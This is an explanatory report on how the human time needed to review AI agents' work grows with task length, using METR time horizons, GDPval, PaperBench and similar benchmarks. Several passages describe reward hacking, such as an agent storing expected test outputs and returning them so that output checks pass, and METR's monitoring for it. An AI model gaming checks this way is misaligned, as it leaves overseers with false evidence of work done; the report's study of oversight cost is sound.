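# How human time to evaluate AI work grows with task length

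## Task length, review time and why the relation matters

An AI agent is a language model with tools, such as a command line or a web browser, that works through a job over many steps without a person directing each one. Suppose a trading firm asks an agent on Tuesday evening to make the program that tests its strategies run thirty times faster without changing the results. The job would take one of the firm's engineers a working week. By Wednesday morning the agent has handed over a few thousand lines of new code, a short report and a log of everything it did, and an engineer has to decide whether the firm should rely on the new program. She could run the old and new versions side by side and finish before lunch, or she could read all of the code, which might take her until Friday. The firm's gain from using the agent depends on how many hours she needs and how that number grows as the jobs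 get longer.

She can't sensibly skip the decision. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its agents now carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but its staff still judge which results to pursue. They have reason to, because even on research jobs of two to four hours, OpenAI's agents finish 46% without human help, as Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

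### Task length and the time horizon

Task length, written L, is the time a skilled person would need to do the task without AI. For the trading program it is 40 hours, whether the agent runs for one hour or ten. Review time, written R, is the time one person spends judging one piece of AI work. The review ratio is R divided by L. If the engineer spends eight hours reviewing the 40-hour job, the ratio is 0.2, and at that rate one full-time reviewer can keep up with agents that produce as much work as five people. If the ratio is above 1, reviewing the work would take her longer than doing the job herself.

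METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, treats a task as a coherent unit of work that nobody could trivially split. In its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, while a typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what came before. The distinction also matters for review, because a firm can divide a thousand separate solutions among a thousand reviewers, but a reviewer who receives only the last tenth of a debugging job will struggle to judge it.

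METR also provides the standard measure of the length of tasks an agent can complete. An agent's time horizon is the task length at which a fitted curve predicts that the agent will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method, which works as follows.

They began by timing people. Professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, attempted the tasks while the researchers recorded how long they took. Each timed attempt is a human baseline, and the study used more than 800 of them, totalling 2,529 hours. The 170 tasks ran from one-second multiple-choice questions to jobs of 30 hours. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation took people 9 minutes, for instance, and writing a script to convert data from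 one format to another took 56. Each task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, an average that one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary mean. (For 21 tasks without baselines the researchers estimated the time, one of several sources of error in measured task lengths.)

Next they ran each AI agent about eight times on every task and marked each run a success or a failure. Where a task had a continuous score, they set a pass mark that represented human performance. They then fitted a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the logarithm of human time:

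p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the length of the task, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Fitting the curve for each agent gives h and β, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. Because the formula uses the logarithm of task length, going from one hour to two lowers the odds of success by the same factor as going from ten hours to twenty.

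The same curve also gives horizons at other success rates. With natural logarithms, the 80% horizon is shorter than the 50% horizon by a factor of 4^(1/β). Kwa and colleagues found it four to six times shorter in practice, which puts β between roughly 0.8 and 1. An agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would then have an 80% horizon of about seven to ten hours.

When a task is as long as the agent's 50% horizon, a reviewer starts with about even odds that the work is right. If she knows the kind of task, she can often make a better prediction. METR gives the example of a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

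The assumption that difficulty for AI rises evenly with the logarithm of human time holds only in part. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems with a flexible curve and found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time but rises close to linearly elsewhere. Moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for AI than moving from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks. This has little effect on the measure's use here, because review becomes time-consuming for multi-hour tasks, which are well above the flat range.

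### How fast the horizon is growing

In the 2025 paper, the 50% horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. It doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. Kwa and colleagues suspected, correctly, that the pace had picked up since 2024. After METR added longer tasks to its suite in early 2026, a LessWrong post, *metr time horizons now 10x year*, put growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, compared with 3.3-fold a year at the seven-month rate.

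Results for individual models support this, though the measurements are noisy. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of the 2025 paper's co-authors, gives a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that its successor, Opus 4.6, came out two and a half months later with a horizon of about 12 hours. The 95% interval for that estimate was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the suite had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. By May, METR had added a warning that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

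METR's update of November 20, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), introduced much longer tasks. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week (about 40 hours), and that the frontier horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. In January, Cotra had forecast a horizon of 24 hours for the end of 2026, with only a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours.

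METR's estimate of how quickly time horizons double is more trustworthy than its estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's earlier analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that lengthens every task by the same factor raises every horizon by that factor and leaves the doubling time unchanged. An error that grew with task length would change the doubling time, and ErnestScribbler could not rule out one such bias, that METR's stronger baseliners did the harder tasks.

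A bigger worry for anyone budgeting review is that the measured tasks are tidier than most paid work, as METR acknowledges. Its original suite consists of self-contained software tasks with clear success criteria, and agents do worse on messier ones. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's chart with records of how agents perform on real jobs inside OpenAI and Google. According to Faisal's summary, the real horizons at 80% success are about 16 minutes at OpenAI (after an adjustment) and 9 minutes at Google, and the extrapolations are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

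Part of that gap may come from the comparison itself. Naam notes that it relies on extrapolations through a general capability index, which may be a poor guide to task length, and that any impossible jobs staff delegated would lower the company figures. But the 46% success rate on two-to-four-hour jobs at OpenAI also suggests a gap, since a benchmark horizon of a work week would imply a much higher rate. A firm that delegates its own 40-hour jobs should probably expect fewer than half to be done correctly.

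### Three activities called evaluation

People use the word "evaluation" for three kinds of checking that differ enormously in what they cost a reviewer.

An outcome check tests the result without anyone reading the work. For the trading program, the engineer feeds the same trades to both versions, confirms that the outputs match and compares the running times. METR builds its standard tasks so that a program can score them this way. Once such a check exists, it takes minutes of human time, and almost the same amount for a week's work as for an hour's. But someone has to write the check, and it covers only what that person thought to test.

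Grading a deliverable means judging the finished product, such as code, a spreadsheet or a report, against what the requester needed. METR found that agents' measured performance drops substantially when graders score the work holistically instead of by algorithm. Some work can only be graded holistically. For the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its own researchers score the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the researchers considered none of them useful. Faisal adds that Claude Opus 5.5 came closest, with a rating of "borderline above the bar".

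Reading a trace means going through the record of the agent's steps, tool calls and intermediate results. A reviewer does this when the agent might have reached a good-looking result in a bad way. The standard example is reward hacking, where an agent earns a passing score by exploiting the check instead of doing the task. The trading agent might have stored the expected outputs of the test trades and returned them, and comparing outputs on those trades would never reveal it.

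METR runs each agent six times per task, about a thousand runs in all, and scores the runs automatically. Language models, keyword searches and staff then flag runs that look like reward hacking, and several human reviewers check the flagged runs and decide on any score changes. The runs alone could in theory finish in about a day, but the whole process takes at least one to two weeks, partly because of human checking and partly because infrastructure breaks and tasks need repair.

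### A formula for review time

A common way to write the relation between review time and task length is

R = k + aL^b

The term k is the time a reviewer needs to understand the task, its materials and its history before judging the work. When task length L is in hours, the coefficient a is the number of hours that reading takes for a one-hour task. The growth exponent b on L determines how fast reading time increases as tasks get longer.

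Dividing the formula by L gives the review ratio, R/L = k/L + aL^(b−1). The context term, k/L, shrinks as tasks get longer, so the ratio on long tasks depends mainly on the reading term, aL^(b−1). If b is below 1 (sublinear growth), doubling the task length less than doubles the reading time, and each hour of agent work takes less time to review as tasks lengthen. If b is exactly 1, reading time grows in proportion to task length, and the ratio approaches a. If b is above 1 (superlinear growth), doubling the task length more than doubles the reading time, and the ratio eventually rises without limit.

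The table below shows the effect for a context cost of half an hour and an a of 0.2. These values are invented for illustration, and the table is not evidence about b. Each cell gives review time in hours, with the review ratio in brackets.

| Task length | b = 0.7 | b = 1 | b = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 1.0 (0.26) | 1.3 (0.33) | 1.7 (0.43) |
| 40 hours | 3.1 (0.08) | 8.5 (0.21) | 24.7 (0.62) |
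| 160 hours | 7.5 (0.05) | 32.5 (0.20) | 147 (0.92) |

For a half-day task, the three exponents give review times within about 40 minutes of one another, so a manager who timed reviews only at that length would have trouble telling them apart. At 40 hours, the engineer reviewing the trading program needs a morning, a full day or three days, depending on the exponent. At 160 hours, about a month of work, her review under the highest exponent takes nearly as long as a colleague would have needed to do the job. Under that exponent, review takes longer than the job once the task exceeds about 212 hours.

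These differences are urgent because the time horizon is growing. If the tasks a firm delegates lengthen as fast as the frontier, tenfold in a year, the reading time per task rises about fivefold if b is 0.7, tenfold if it is 1 and twentyfold if it is 1.3.

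## Estimating how long the task would take a person

The review ratios above all assume that the task length is known. For the trading program, the 40 hours is a guess at how long the reviewing engineer would have needed to do the job, because the agent did it instead. If she would have needed only 20 hours, her eight-hour review has a ratio of 0.4 instead of 0.2. A firm can get a better estimate by paying people to do the task and timing them. METR has done this hundreds of times, though rarely for tasks longer than a working day.

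### Timing people

If the firm copied METR's procedure for the trading program, it would hire a few outside engineers who don't know it. METR contracts skilled professionals, most of whom attended one of the world's top 100 universities. It generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the agent and asks them to finish as quickly as possible. Kwa and colleagues also paid extra for speed or success, since a person on a flat hourly rate has little reason to hurry.

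A scoring program then checks whether each attempt succeeded, using the same test for people and agents. According to Fithian, each task typically has about four attempts. METR discards the failures and takes the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts.

The estimated length of a task depends on which average is used. If three engineers take 4, 6 and 18 hours, the geometric mean is 7.6 hours and the ordinary mean is 9.3. According to METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), using the ordinary mean would raise its averages by about 25%. The ordinary mean is the right one for calculating how many hours of labour agents replaced across a hundred tasks, because the total includes the slow people's hours. A review ratio of 0.25 based on METR's lengths would fall to about 0.2 with the ordinary mean.

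METR thinks its task lengths are probably too long for anyone who already knows the project. It describes a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could finish in two hours. The firm can use either an outsider's time or its own engineer's time as L, as long as it uses the same one for every task.

Some of the lengths were also measured with people who had help from AI. According to *WeirdML time horizons*, METR allowed people to use language models on the tasks from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. This presumably made the recorded lengths shorter than the unaided times.

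Unaided times are also getting harder to collect. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush et al., 2026) describes a METR study of how much AI speeds up software developers. More and more developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which the researchers believe changed who signed up. This wasn't a baselining project, but a firm that wants unaided times also needs engineers who are willing to work without AI, and they may not be typical of its staff.

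### Failed attempts

Some people give up, run out of time or submit something that doesn't pass. METR leaves their times out of the average, arguing that they often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. The post *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* says METR also plays down its data on how often people succeed, arguing that participants had too little incentive to finish long tasks.

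Leaving these attempts out probably makes the lengths too short. Suppose two engineers finish the trading job in 6 and 8 hours, and a third gives up after 12. METR's method gives an average of 6.9 hours. The third engineer's attempt suggests that she needed more than 12 hours, and even counting her time as 12 would raise the average to 8.3. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use when patients leave a trial early, can include her time as "more than 12 hours" when estimating the average.

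ErnestScribbler took failed attempts into account in the November 2026 reanalysis, and time horizons rose by 28 to 47%. METR agrees that survival analysis would increase its estimates of task length. Its reason for leaving out failures isn't very convincing for people who stopped before finishing. If an engineer quits after 12 hours because another client called, her attempt still shows that 12 hours weren't enough for her. The reason is more convincing for someone who misread the instructions and submitted the wrong thing after three hours, or who spent most of the 12 hours on something else. The right correction depends on how many failures of each kind there were, so it may well be smaller than 28%.

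### From timing to estimating

When METR has no reliable times for a task, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while testing the task for faults. This was uncommon in the original suite, where 21 of 170 tasks had estimated lengths. Time Horizon 1.1, the version METR released in January 2026, added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised the human times of 26. Fithian reports that 29% of its lengths are estimates. Most of the longest tasks are in this group:

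| | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more with timed attempts | 6 | 5 |

METR estimated how long 26 of the 31 long tasks (84%) would take a person. Combined with Fithian's figure, this implies that METR estimated times for only about a fifth of the shorter tasks.

The main obstacle is cost. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* gives a modest example in which two people each attempt 50 new tasks of 32 hours. That takes 3,200 hours of specialist time, more than the 2,529 hours behind all the baselines in METR's 2025 paper, and the post estimates the cost at over a million dollars. This implies more than $300 an hour, which seems high compared with the $150 METR once paid developers. But even at $150 an hour, the total would be $480,000, and some attempts would fail.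 For the trading firm, four attempts at one 40-hour job would cost $24,000 at the same rate, much more than it would save by delegating the job once.

METR's November 2026 task suite probably also relies heavily on estimates. Newsroom America describes the added tasks as "estimated to take humans far longer" than the original ones. Kinniment and colleagues cover difficulty estimation and baselining in the same appendix, which suggests that the suite uses both. Anyone who uses a 40-hour length from this suite should check whether a person ever did the task.

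### How wrong the lengths could be

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) measures the errors in both methods. For timed attempts, it compares the times of different people who completed the same task. For estimates, it uses tasks whose length an expert had guessed before anyone tried them. About 80% of single attempts fall within a factor of three of the true length, and 80% of estimates within a factor of four.

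By this measure, an expert's guess is only a little less accurate than timing one person. The advantage of timing comes from averaging several people's times, because their errors partly cancel. METR models the errors as normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of 0.78 for one attempt, 0.78/√n for the average of n attempts, and 1.05 for an estimate. The table applies these figures to a task with a recorded length of 40 hours and an eight-hour review.

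| Source of the 40-hour figure | 80% range for the true length | Review ratio over that range |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's estimate | 10 to 150 hours | 0.05 to 0.8 |
| One successful attempt | 15 to 110 hours | 0.07 to 0.5 |
| Average of two | 20 to 80 hours | 0.1 to 0.4 |
| Average of four | 24 to 66 hours | 0.12 to 0.33 |

With only an estimate, the firm can't tell whether its engineer is saving almost all of the time the job would take or hardly any of it. The real uncertainty may be even larger, because METR could check estimates only on tasks that somebody had completed, and few of those were long. The table also leaves out any error that all the timed people share, such as error from their unfamiliarity with the project.

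Estimates for the longest tasks are also likely to be too high on average. If a manager picks the ten longest jobs from a list of estimates, some will be there only because the estimator guessed too high. METR expects the same effect in its suite. When it capped every length at eight hours, recent models' 50% horizons fell by 10 to 15%. It also added extra random error to the lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to lengths with no error. This suggested that removing the errors would lower the frontier horizons by about 30%, although METR couldn't rule out any reduction between zero and 60%.

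A 30% cut would roughly cancel the increase that ErnestScribbler found from counting failed attempts. Both corrections are imprecise, so I don't take this as evidence that the published horizons are right, but any overall error could be in either direction.

Random errors matter much less for the growth trend than for a single task. When ErnestScribbler let the human times vary instead of treating them as exact, the doubling time barely changed and the confidence intervals around the horizons widened by only 14%. With over a hundred tasks, guesses that are too high offset guesses that are too low, but a manager estimating one task has no other guesses to offset hers. An error that pushes all the estimates in the same direction doesn't cancel, and one as large as the typical difference between two people's times is enough to cause the 2.3-fold shift in horizons mentioned earlier.

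The choice of tasks affects the trend more than how they are timed. When METR moved to Time Horizon 1.1, its estimate of the time horizon's doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55%, while an early GPT-4 model's fell by 57%. METR attributes the changes mainly to the new mix of tasks and to chance variation between runs.

### Length and difficulty

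Even a perfectly measured task length is only a rough guide to how hard the task is for an agent, and so to how likely a reviewer is to find mistakes. Fithian's spline study, published in October 2026, scores each task's difficulty based on which AI systems solved it, then relates the scores to human time with a flexible curve (a spline) instead of METR's straight line.

To test the curve, Fithian divided the 79 families of similar tasks into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four. The curve predicted better than the straight line on all 12 measures. Most of the gain came from older systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, where the curve is nearly flat. For the strongest systems the two methods give almost the same results, so the study gives little reason to revise their horizons.

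The study gives more reason for caution about week-long tasks. Its data stop at about 30 hours, and Fithian sees no reason why the relation must stay straight beyond that. If it flattens again, an 80-hour task might be barely harder for an agent than a 40-hour one. The study also assumes the human times are correct, so it can't show whether a bend comes from the tasks or from errors in timing them.

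### Other ways to measure length

Office work is easier to time because the tasks are shorter. In *OmegaUse-OfficeVal*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 100 jobs involving documents, spreadsheets and presentations, which take people 2.3 hours on average and 8.35 hours at most. Annotators do each job without language models, under a payment scheme designed for the timing. The researchers compare two annotators' times and bring in a third person if the times diverge.

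This rule is a good model for a firm with a limited budget because it requires extra spending only where the task's length is in doubt. It would save less on tasks like METR's because, with METR's spread, two people's times would differ by more than a factor of two on about half of tasks and by more than a factor of three on about a third. Two attempts at each of the 100 office jobs take about 460 hours, whereas two attempts at each of 100 week-long jobs would take 8,000 hours.

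A firm can estimate task time from jobs its staff have already done, which avoids paying for duplicate work. It can ask the person who did the job how long it took and have a colleague with similar experience check the answer. The colleague can catch an implausible figure, but both may forget the same interruptions and dead ends. Edit logs, which record when someone changed a file, don't depend on memory, but they omit time spent reading or thinking. Someone has to decide whether a 40-minute gap was spent thinking or at lunch. Both methods become less reliable when people work with AI. Becker and colleagues found that they couldn't trust the recorded times of developers who ran several agents at once.

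The cheapest option is to ask a language model. *WeirdML time horizons* uses model predictions of how long a typical AI researcher would need without AI, and states that it has no measured times to check them against. A firm could do better by timing people on a few of its own tasks and comparing those times with the model's predictions.

### What an error in length does to the review ratio

Suppose a reviewer spends 10.8 hours on a task with a recorded length of 40 hours, a ratio of 27%. If the recorded length is 50% higher than the true length, the true length is 40/1.5, or 26.7 hours, and the true ratio is 10.8/26.7, or about 40%. Delegating therefore saves the firm 15.9 hours of skilled work per task, rather than the 29.2 hours it had estimated.

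If every length is 50% too high, every ratio rises by the same factor and the growth exponent b stays the same. An error that grows with length does change the exponent. Suppose the firm records 4-hour tasks accurately but records 40-hour tasks as 60 hours. If reading time is proportional to true length, it rises tenfold between the two while the recorded length rises fifteenfold. The firm would calculate an exponent of 0.85 and wrongly conclude that long tasks take less time to review relative to their length.

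Random errors push the exponent down too. When a firm fits a straight line to the logarithms of reading time and recorded length, the exponent it finds is, on average,

b × V / (V + s²)

where V is the variance of the logarithm of true length and s is the standard deviation of the errors. For tasks spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 1 and 40 hours, V is about 1.13. With METR's figure of 1.05 for the error in expert estimates, a true exponent of 1.3 would come out at about 0.66. With the average of four timed attempts per task, it would come out at about 1.15. A firm that relied on estimates could therefore conclude that review gets cheaper per hour of work as tasks lengthen, when it actually gets more expensive.

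## Timing experts who grade finished deliverables

The most useful figures on how long professionals take to grade AI work come from OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 1,320 tasks drawn from the real work of people in 44 occupations. The researchers measured both task length and review time for 220 of the tasks. On average, the task took a professional 404 minutes (6.7 hours) and grading took 109 minutes, a review ratio of 0.27.

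### How OpenAI measured the two times

Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the deliverable a professional produced in response. The professionals, who had 14 years of experience on average, reported how long each task had taken them. Several people from the same occupation then checked the figures and corrected errors. This is the low-cost method described in the previous section.

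An expert from the same occupation opened the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled deliverables, then ranked the deliverables and gave detailed reasons. The grader wasn't told which deliverable came from a person, although style sometimes revealed this (Grok occasionally referred to itself by name). Software logged the time. The 109 minutes covers only each expert's first grading of a task, when the request and files were still new. The average over all comparisons was "over an hour".

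So the ratio is a logged time divided by a remembered one. If the professionals overstated their hours by 50%, the true ratio would be about 0.4. The paper's table of task characteristics also gives an average length of 9.49 hours for the same 220 tasks, which would lower the ratio to 0.19. A firm that uses GDPval's ratio for a budget should probably allow for a range of 0.2 to 0.4.

The ratio of average review time to average task length may not hold for a single task. Half of the 220 tasks took five hours or less, and the longest took 100. The ratio gives the right total review time for a similar mix of tasks, but it doesn't show how long the 100-hour task took to grade.

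### When trying the model saves time

Patwardhan and colleagues used the two times to work out whether a professional should try an AI model before doing a task unaided. In their simplest procedure, the model produces a deliverable and the professional reviews it. If it isn't good enough, the professional does the whole task from scratch. The expected time is

M + R + (1 − w)L

where M is the time the model takes and w is the chance that its deliverable is good enough. For w they used the model's win rate, meaning how often graders rated its deliverable better than the human one.

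Without the model, the task takes L. Trying the model saves time if M + R + (1 − w)L is less than L, which simplifies to

w > (M + R)/L

GPT-5 was 90 times as fast as the professionals, so its M was about 4.5 minutes. Its break-even win rate was (4.5 + 109)/404, or 28%. Since M is so small, this is almost the same as the review ratio of 0.27, so a manager can read the review ratio as the success rate above which delegating saves time.

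Putting each model's figures into the formula gives the speed improvements that the paper reports:

| Model | Win rate | Expected time | Speed compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 464 minutes | 0.87x |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 398 minutes | 1.02x |
| o3 | 35.2% | 373 minutes | 1.08x |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 360 minutes | 1.12x |

GPT-4o was well below break-even and cost the professional an extra hour per task. GPT-5 saved 44 minutes out of 404.

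The professional could also keep asking for new attempts until she gets a good deliverable, in which case the expected time is (M + R)/w. For GPT-5 that is 291 minutes, a speed-up of 1.39x, while GPT-4o would more than double the time. The break-even win rate is still 28%. But the calculation assumes that each new attempt has the same chance of success. METR's results for GPT-5 cast doubt on that, because the agent failed every time on about a third of tasks near its time horizon. Patwardhan and colleagues think the calculation underestimates the speed-up, because a professional would improve the prompt after a failure and review the next version faster.

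The break-even win rate was a little lower when measured in money. The average review cost $86 in wages and the average task $361. GPT-5 itself added less than a dollar, so trying it saved money if its win rate was above 24%.

Suppose the engineer takes eight hours to review the trading program from the start of the report, and the agent works overnight so that nobody waits for it. The break-even success rate is 8/40, or 20%. If the agent succeeds on 40% of such jobs, the expected time is 8 + 0.6 × 40 = 32 hours, and the firm saves a working day. If the review takes 16 hours at the same success rate, the firm saves nothing.

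### Success rates since GPT-5

The win rates in the table date from 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. With GDPval's times and GPT-5's speed, the expected time would fall to 275 minutes for a model that won 60% of the time and to 194 minutes for one that won 80%. Even with a model that always won, the task would take 113.5 minutes, nearly all of it review, so the speed-up can't exceed about 3.6x unless people review faster.

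Newer agents also spend longer on a task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports about 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. If a GDPval task took that long, the break-even rate would rise to 37% for a professional who waited for the agent to finish, and would be 27% for one who did other work in the meantime.

How often current models succeed depends on the work and the standard. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief* how Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, including graphic design, short research reports and research planning. Each model had one attempt at each task and about as much context as a new hire. The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee. But Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) say in *We tried to automate Epoch* that any of this work would have been rejected or sent back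 for revision if a person had submitted it, so w in the formula is close to zero. No model met the employee standard in November either, when Hong reported results for Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

Epoch's choice of tasks makes the models look somewhat worse than they are. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task, for which w is above one half, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try and Epoch now partly automates that step. If a test drops each task once models can do it, w for the remaining tasks will stay low even as models take over more of the job.

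In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) criticise GDPval for choosing its fields by their share of GDP when AI is having most of its effect in a few areas. They test models on 206 professional tasks in fields such as chip design, cybersecurity and quantitative trading. If they are right, the trading firm has little reason to expect GDPval's average review ratio to hold for its own work.

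### Where the rule misjudges the savings

Using the win rate for w understates how often the model's work is usable, because a deliverable can lose to an expert's and still be good enough to use. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to review a sample of the GPT-5 deliverables that had lost. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar". About 29% of the ratings were bad or catastrophic, and in 23% of cases the new expert preferred GPT-5's version. If a firm accepted anything that wasn't bad or catastrophic, and the same shares applied to all the GPT-5 deliverables that didn't win, the firm would redo only about 18% of all GPT-5 deliverables, and the expected time would fall from 360 minutes to 185.

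The formula also assumes that a rejected deliverable is worthless, which is sometimes true. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, a researcher describes an article by Claude Opus 4.5 that looked fine at first but had so many stylistic and factual problems that rewriting it from scratch seemed better than fixing it. In other cases, a reviewer can fix a few mistakes and keep the rest. With GDPval's times, trying GPT-5 saves time even at a win rate of zero if repairing a failed deliverable takes less than about 72% of the time needed to do the task from scratch.

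Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison also leaves out the review of human work. If a supervisor would spend 109 minutes checking a colleague's deliverable anyway, the break-even rate drops from 28% to about 22%.

Other assumptions favour the model. The formula treats the reviewer's verdict as correct, although two of GDPval's expert graders agreed only 71% of the time. It also doesn't account for serious mistakes that get through. The experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing deliverables, or roughly one in 55 of all its deliverables, as catastrophic, for mistakes such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. GPT-5 saves about 40 hours over 55 tasks, so one missed mistake that took more than 40 hours to fix would cancel the gain.

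Win rates were also highest on tasks under two hours and fell steadily as tasks got longer. A manager who applies the average win rate to a 40-hour job will probably overestimate the saving.

### Grading research replications and freelance projects

Review takes much longer when the deliverable is a research project. In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) asked agents to replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, which means understanding the paper, writing all the code and running the experiments. They worked with an author of each paper to break the replication into pass-or-fail criteria. The 20 papers have 8,316 criteria in total, an average of 416 each, though one paper has 69 and another 1,963.

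In early trials, expert graders took tens of hours per submission. For a cost comparison, the researchers assumed 12 hours at $100 an hour. They had designed each criterion so that an expert who knew the paper could check it in under 15 minutes, so checking all 416 criteria could take up to 104 hours. Grading them in 12 hours would leave less than two minutes for each.

The length of these tasks is harder to estimate. Starace and colleagues say that a replication takes an expert at least several days. They hired eight people who had or were working towards a PhD in machine learning, collected three attempts at each of four papers, and let the best attempt at each continue beyond the first week. On three of the papers, the best attempts met only 41.4% of the weighted criteria after 48 hours. Those hours include time when a participant's computer ran experiments unattended, and participants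 could use AI assistants, so 48 hours isn't an exact measure of unaided labour. If a full replication takes more than 48 hours, a 12-hour review has a ratio below 0.25, and a 30-hour review has a ratio below 0.63.

Neither figure includes writing the criteria, which took many tens of hours per paper. Starace and colleagues used each paper's criteria for about 32 agent runs, or 646 in total. A firm that wrote a similar list for one job might spend longer writing it than grading the work. Grading all 646 runs by hand would have taken about 7,750 hours at 12 hours each, so the researchers had a language model do it, at about $66 per submission.

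The *Remote Labor Index* (2025), a test of AI agents on freelance projects, requires far less time from its graders. They spend at most 20 minutes deciding, as a reasonable client would, whether an agent has completed a project. When they compare two AI deliverables, the limit is 30 minutes. Preliminary tests suggested that this was ample for most projects. Three people judge each deliverable and the majority decides, so a verdict can take up to an hour of human time.

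Spending 20 minutes reviewing a ten-hour project would give a review ratio of 0.03, about an eighth of GDPval's. The ratio is probably this low partly because most of the work was easy to reject. According to a reader's comment on Hong and colleagues' post, the best agent completed 2.5% of the 240 projects, and more than a third of the failures were incomplete or malformed. A grader can reject a video that stops halfway, for example, without judging the editing.

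The table gives review time per grader. The 48 hours for PaperBench is a minimum, and the ten hours for the freelance projects is an example.

| Source | Task length | Review time | Review ratio | What the grader decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patwardhan and colleagues | 6.7 hours on average | 1.8 hours, logged | 0.27 | Which deliverable is better |
| Starace and colleagues, assumed cost | Over 48 hours | 12 hours | Below 0.25 | Whether the work meets each of about 416 criteria |
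| Starace and colleagues, early trials | Over 48 hours | Tens of hours (30 used here) | Below 0.63 | The same |
| *Remote Labor Index*, verdict | 10 hours (example) | Up to 20 minutes | Up to 0.03 | Whether the agent has completed the project |
| *Remote Labor Index*, comparison | 10 hours (example) | Up to 30 minutes | Up to 0.05 | Which of two AI deliverables is better |

Fitting a growth exponent to these rows would be a mistake because the tasks differ in kind as well as length, only one of the review times comes from a log, and the graders were doing different jobs.

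### Ranking two deliverables and certifying one

A GDPval grader compares at least two deliverables for the same request, one of them a professional's finished work. Reading more than one adds time, but differences between them show her where to look, such as when two spreadsheets give different totals. She can miss a mistake that both contain and still rank them correctly, and she can stop once one is clearly better.

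A reviewer at a firm usually has a single deliverable and has to decide whether the firm can rely on it. The engineer with the trading program, for example, has no second rewrite to compare it with. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), staff made this kind of judgement when they graded one randomly chosen run per task by hand, asking whether the agent's code was good enough to merge into the project.

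Approving good work can take much longer than rejecting bad work. People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can't Finish Without You* describes how the freelance marketplace Upwork tested AI agents on 322 jobs that human freelancers had already completed for paying clients. Experts wrote between 5 and 20 acceptance criteria for each job and marked some as critical. A grader can fail a job as soon as she finds that the agent missed one critical criterion, but she has to check every critical criterion before she can pass it.

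Average review time may therefore rise as agents improve, even if the tasks stay the same length. Suppose it takes 20 minutes to reject a deliverable and three hours to approve one (both figures are invented). The average review then takes 28 minutes if 5% of the work is good enough, and almost two hours if 60% is. The low limits in the *Remote Labor Index* may not last. The *Remote Labor Index* itself expects more complex AI deliverables to require more experienced evaluators and longer evaluations.

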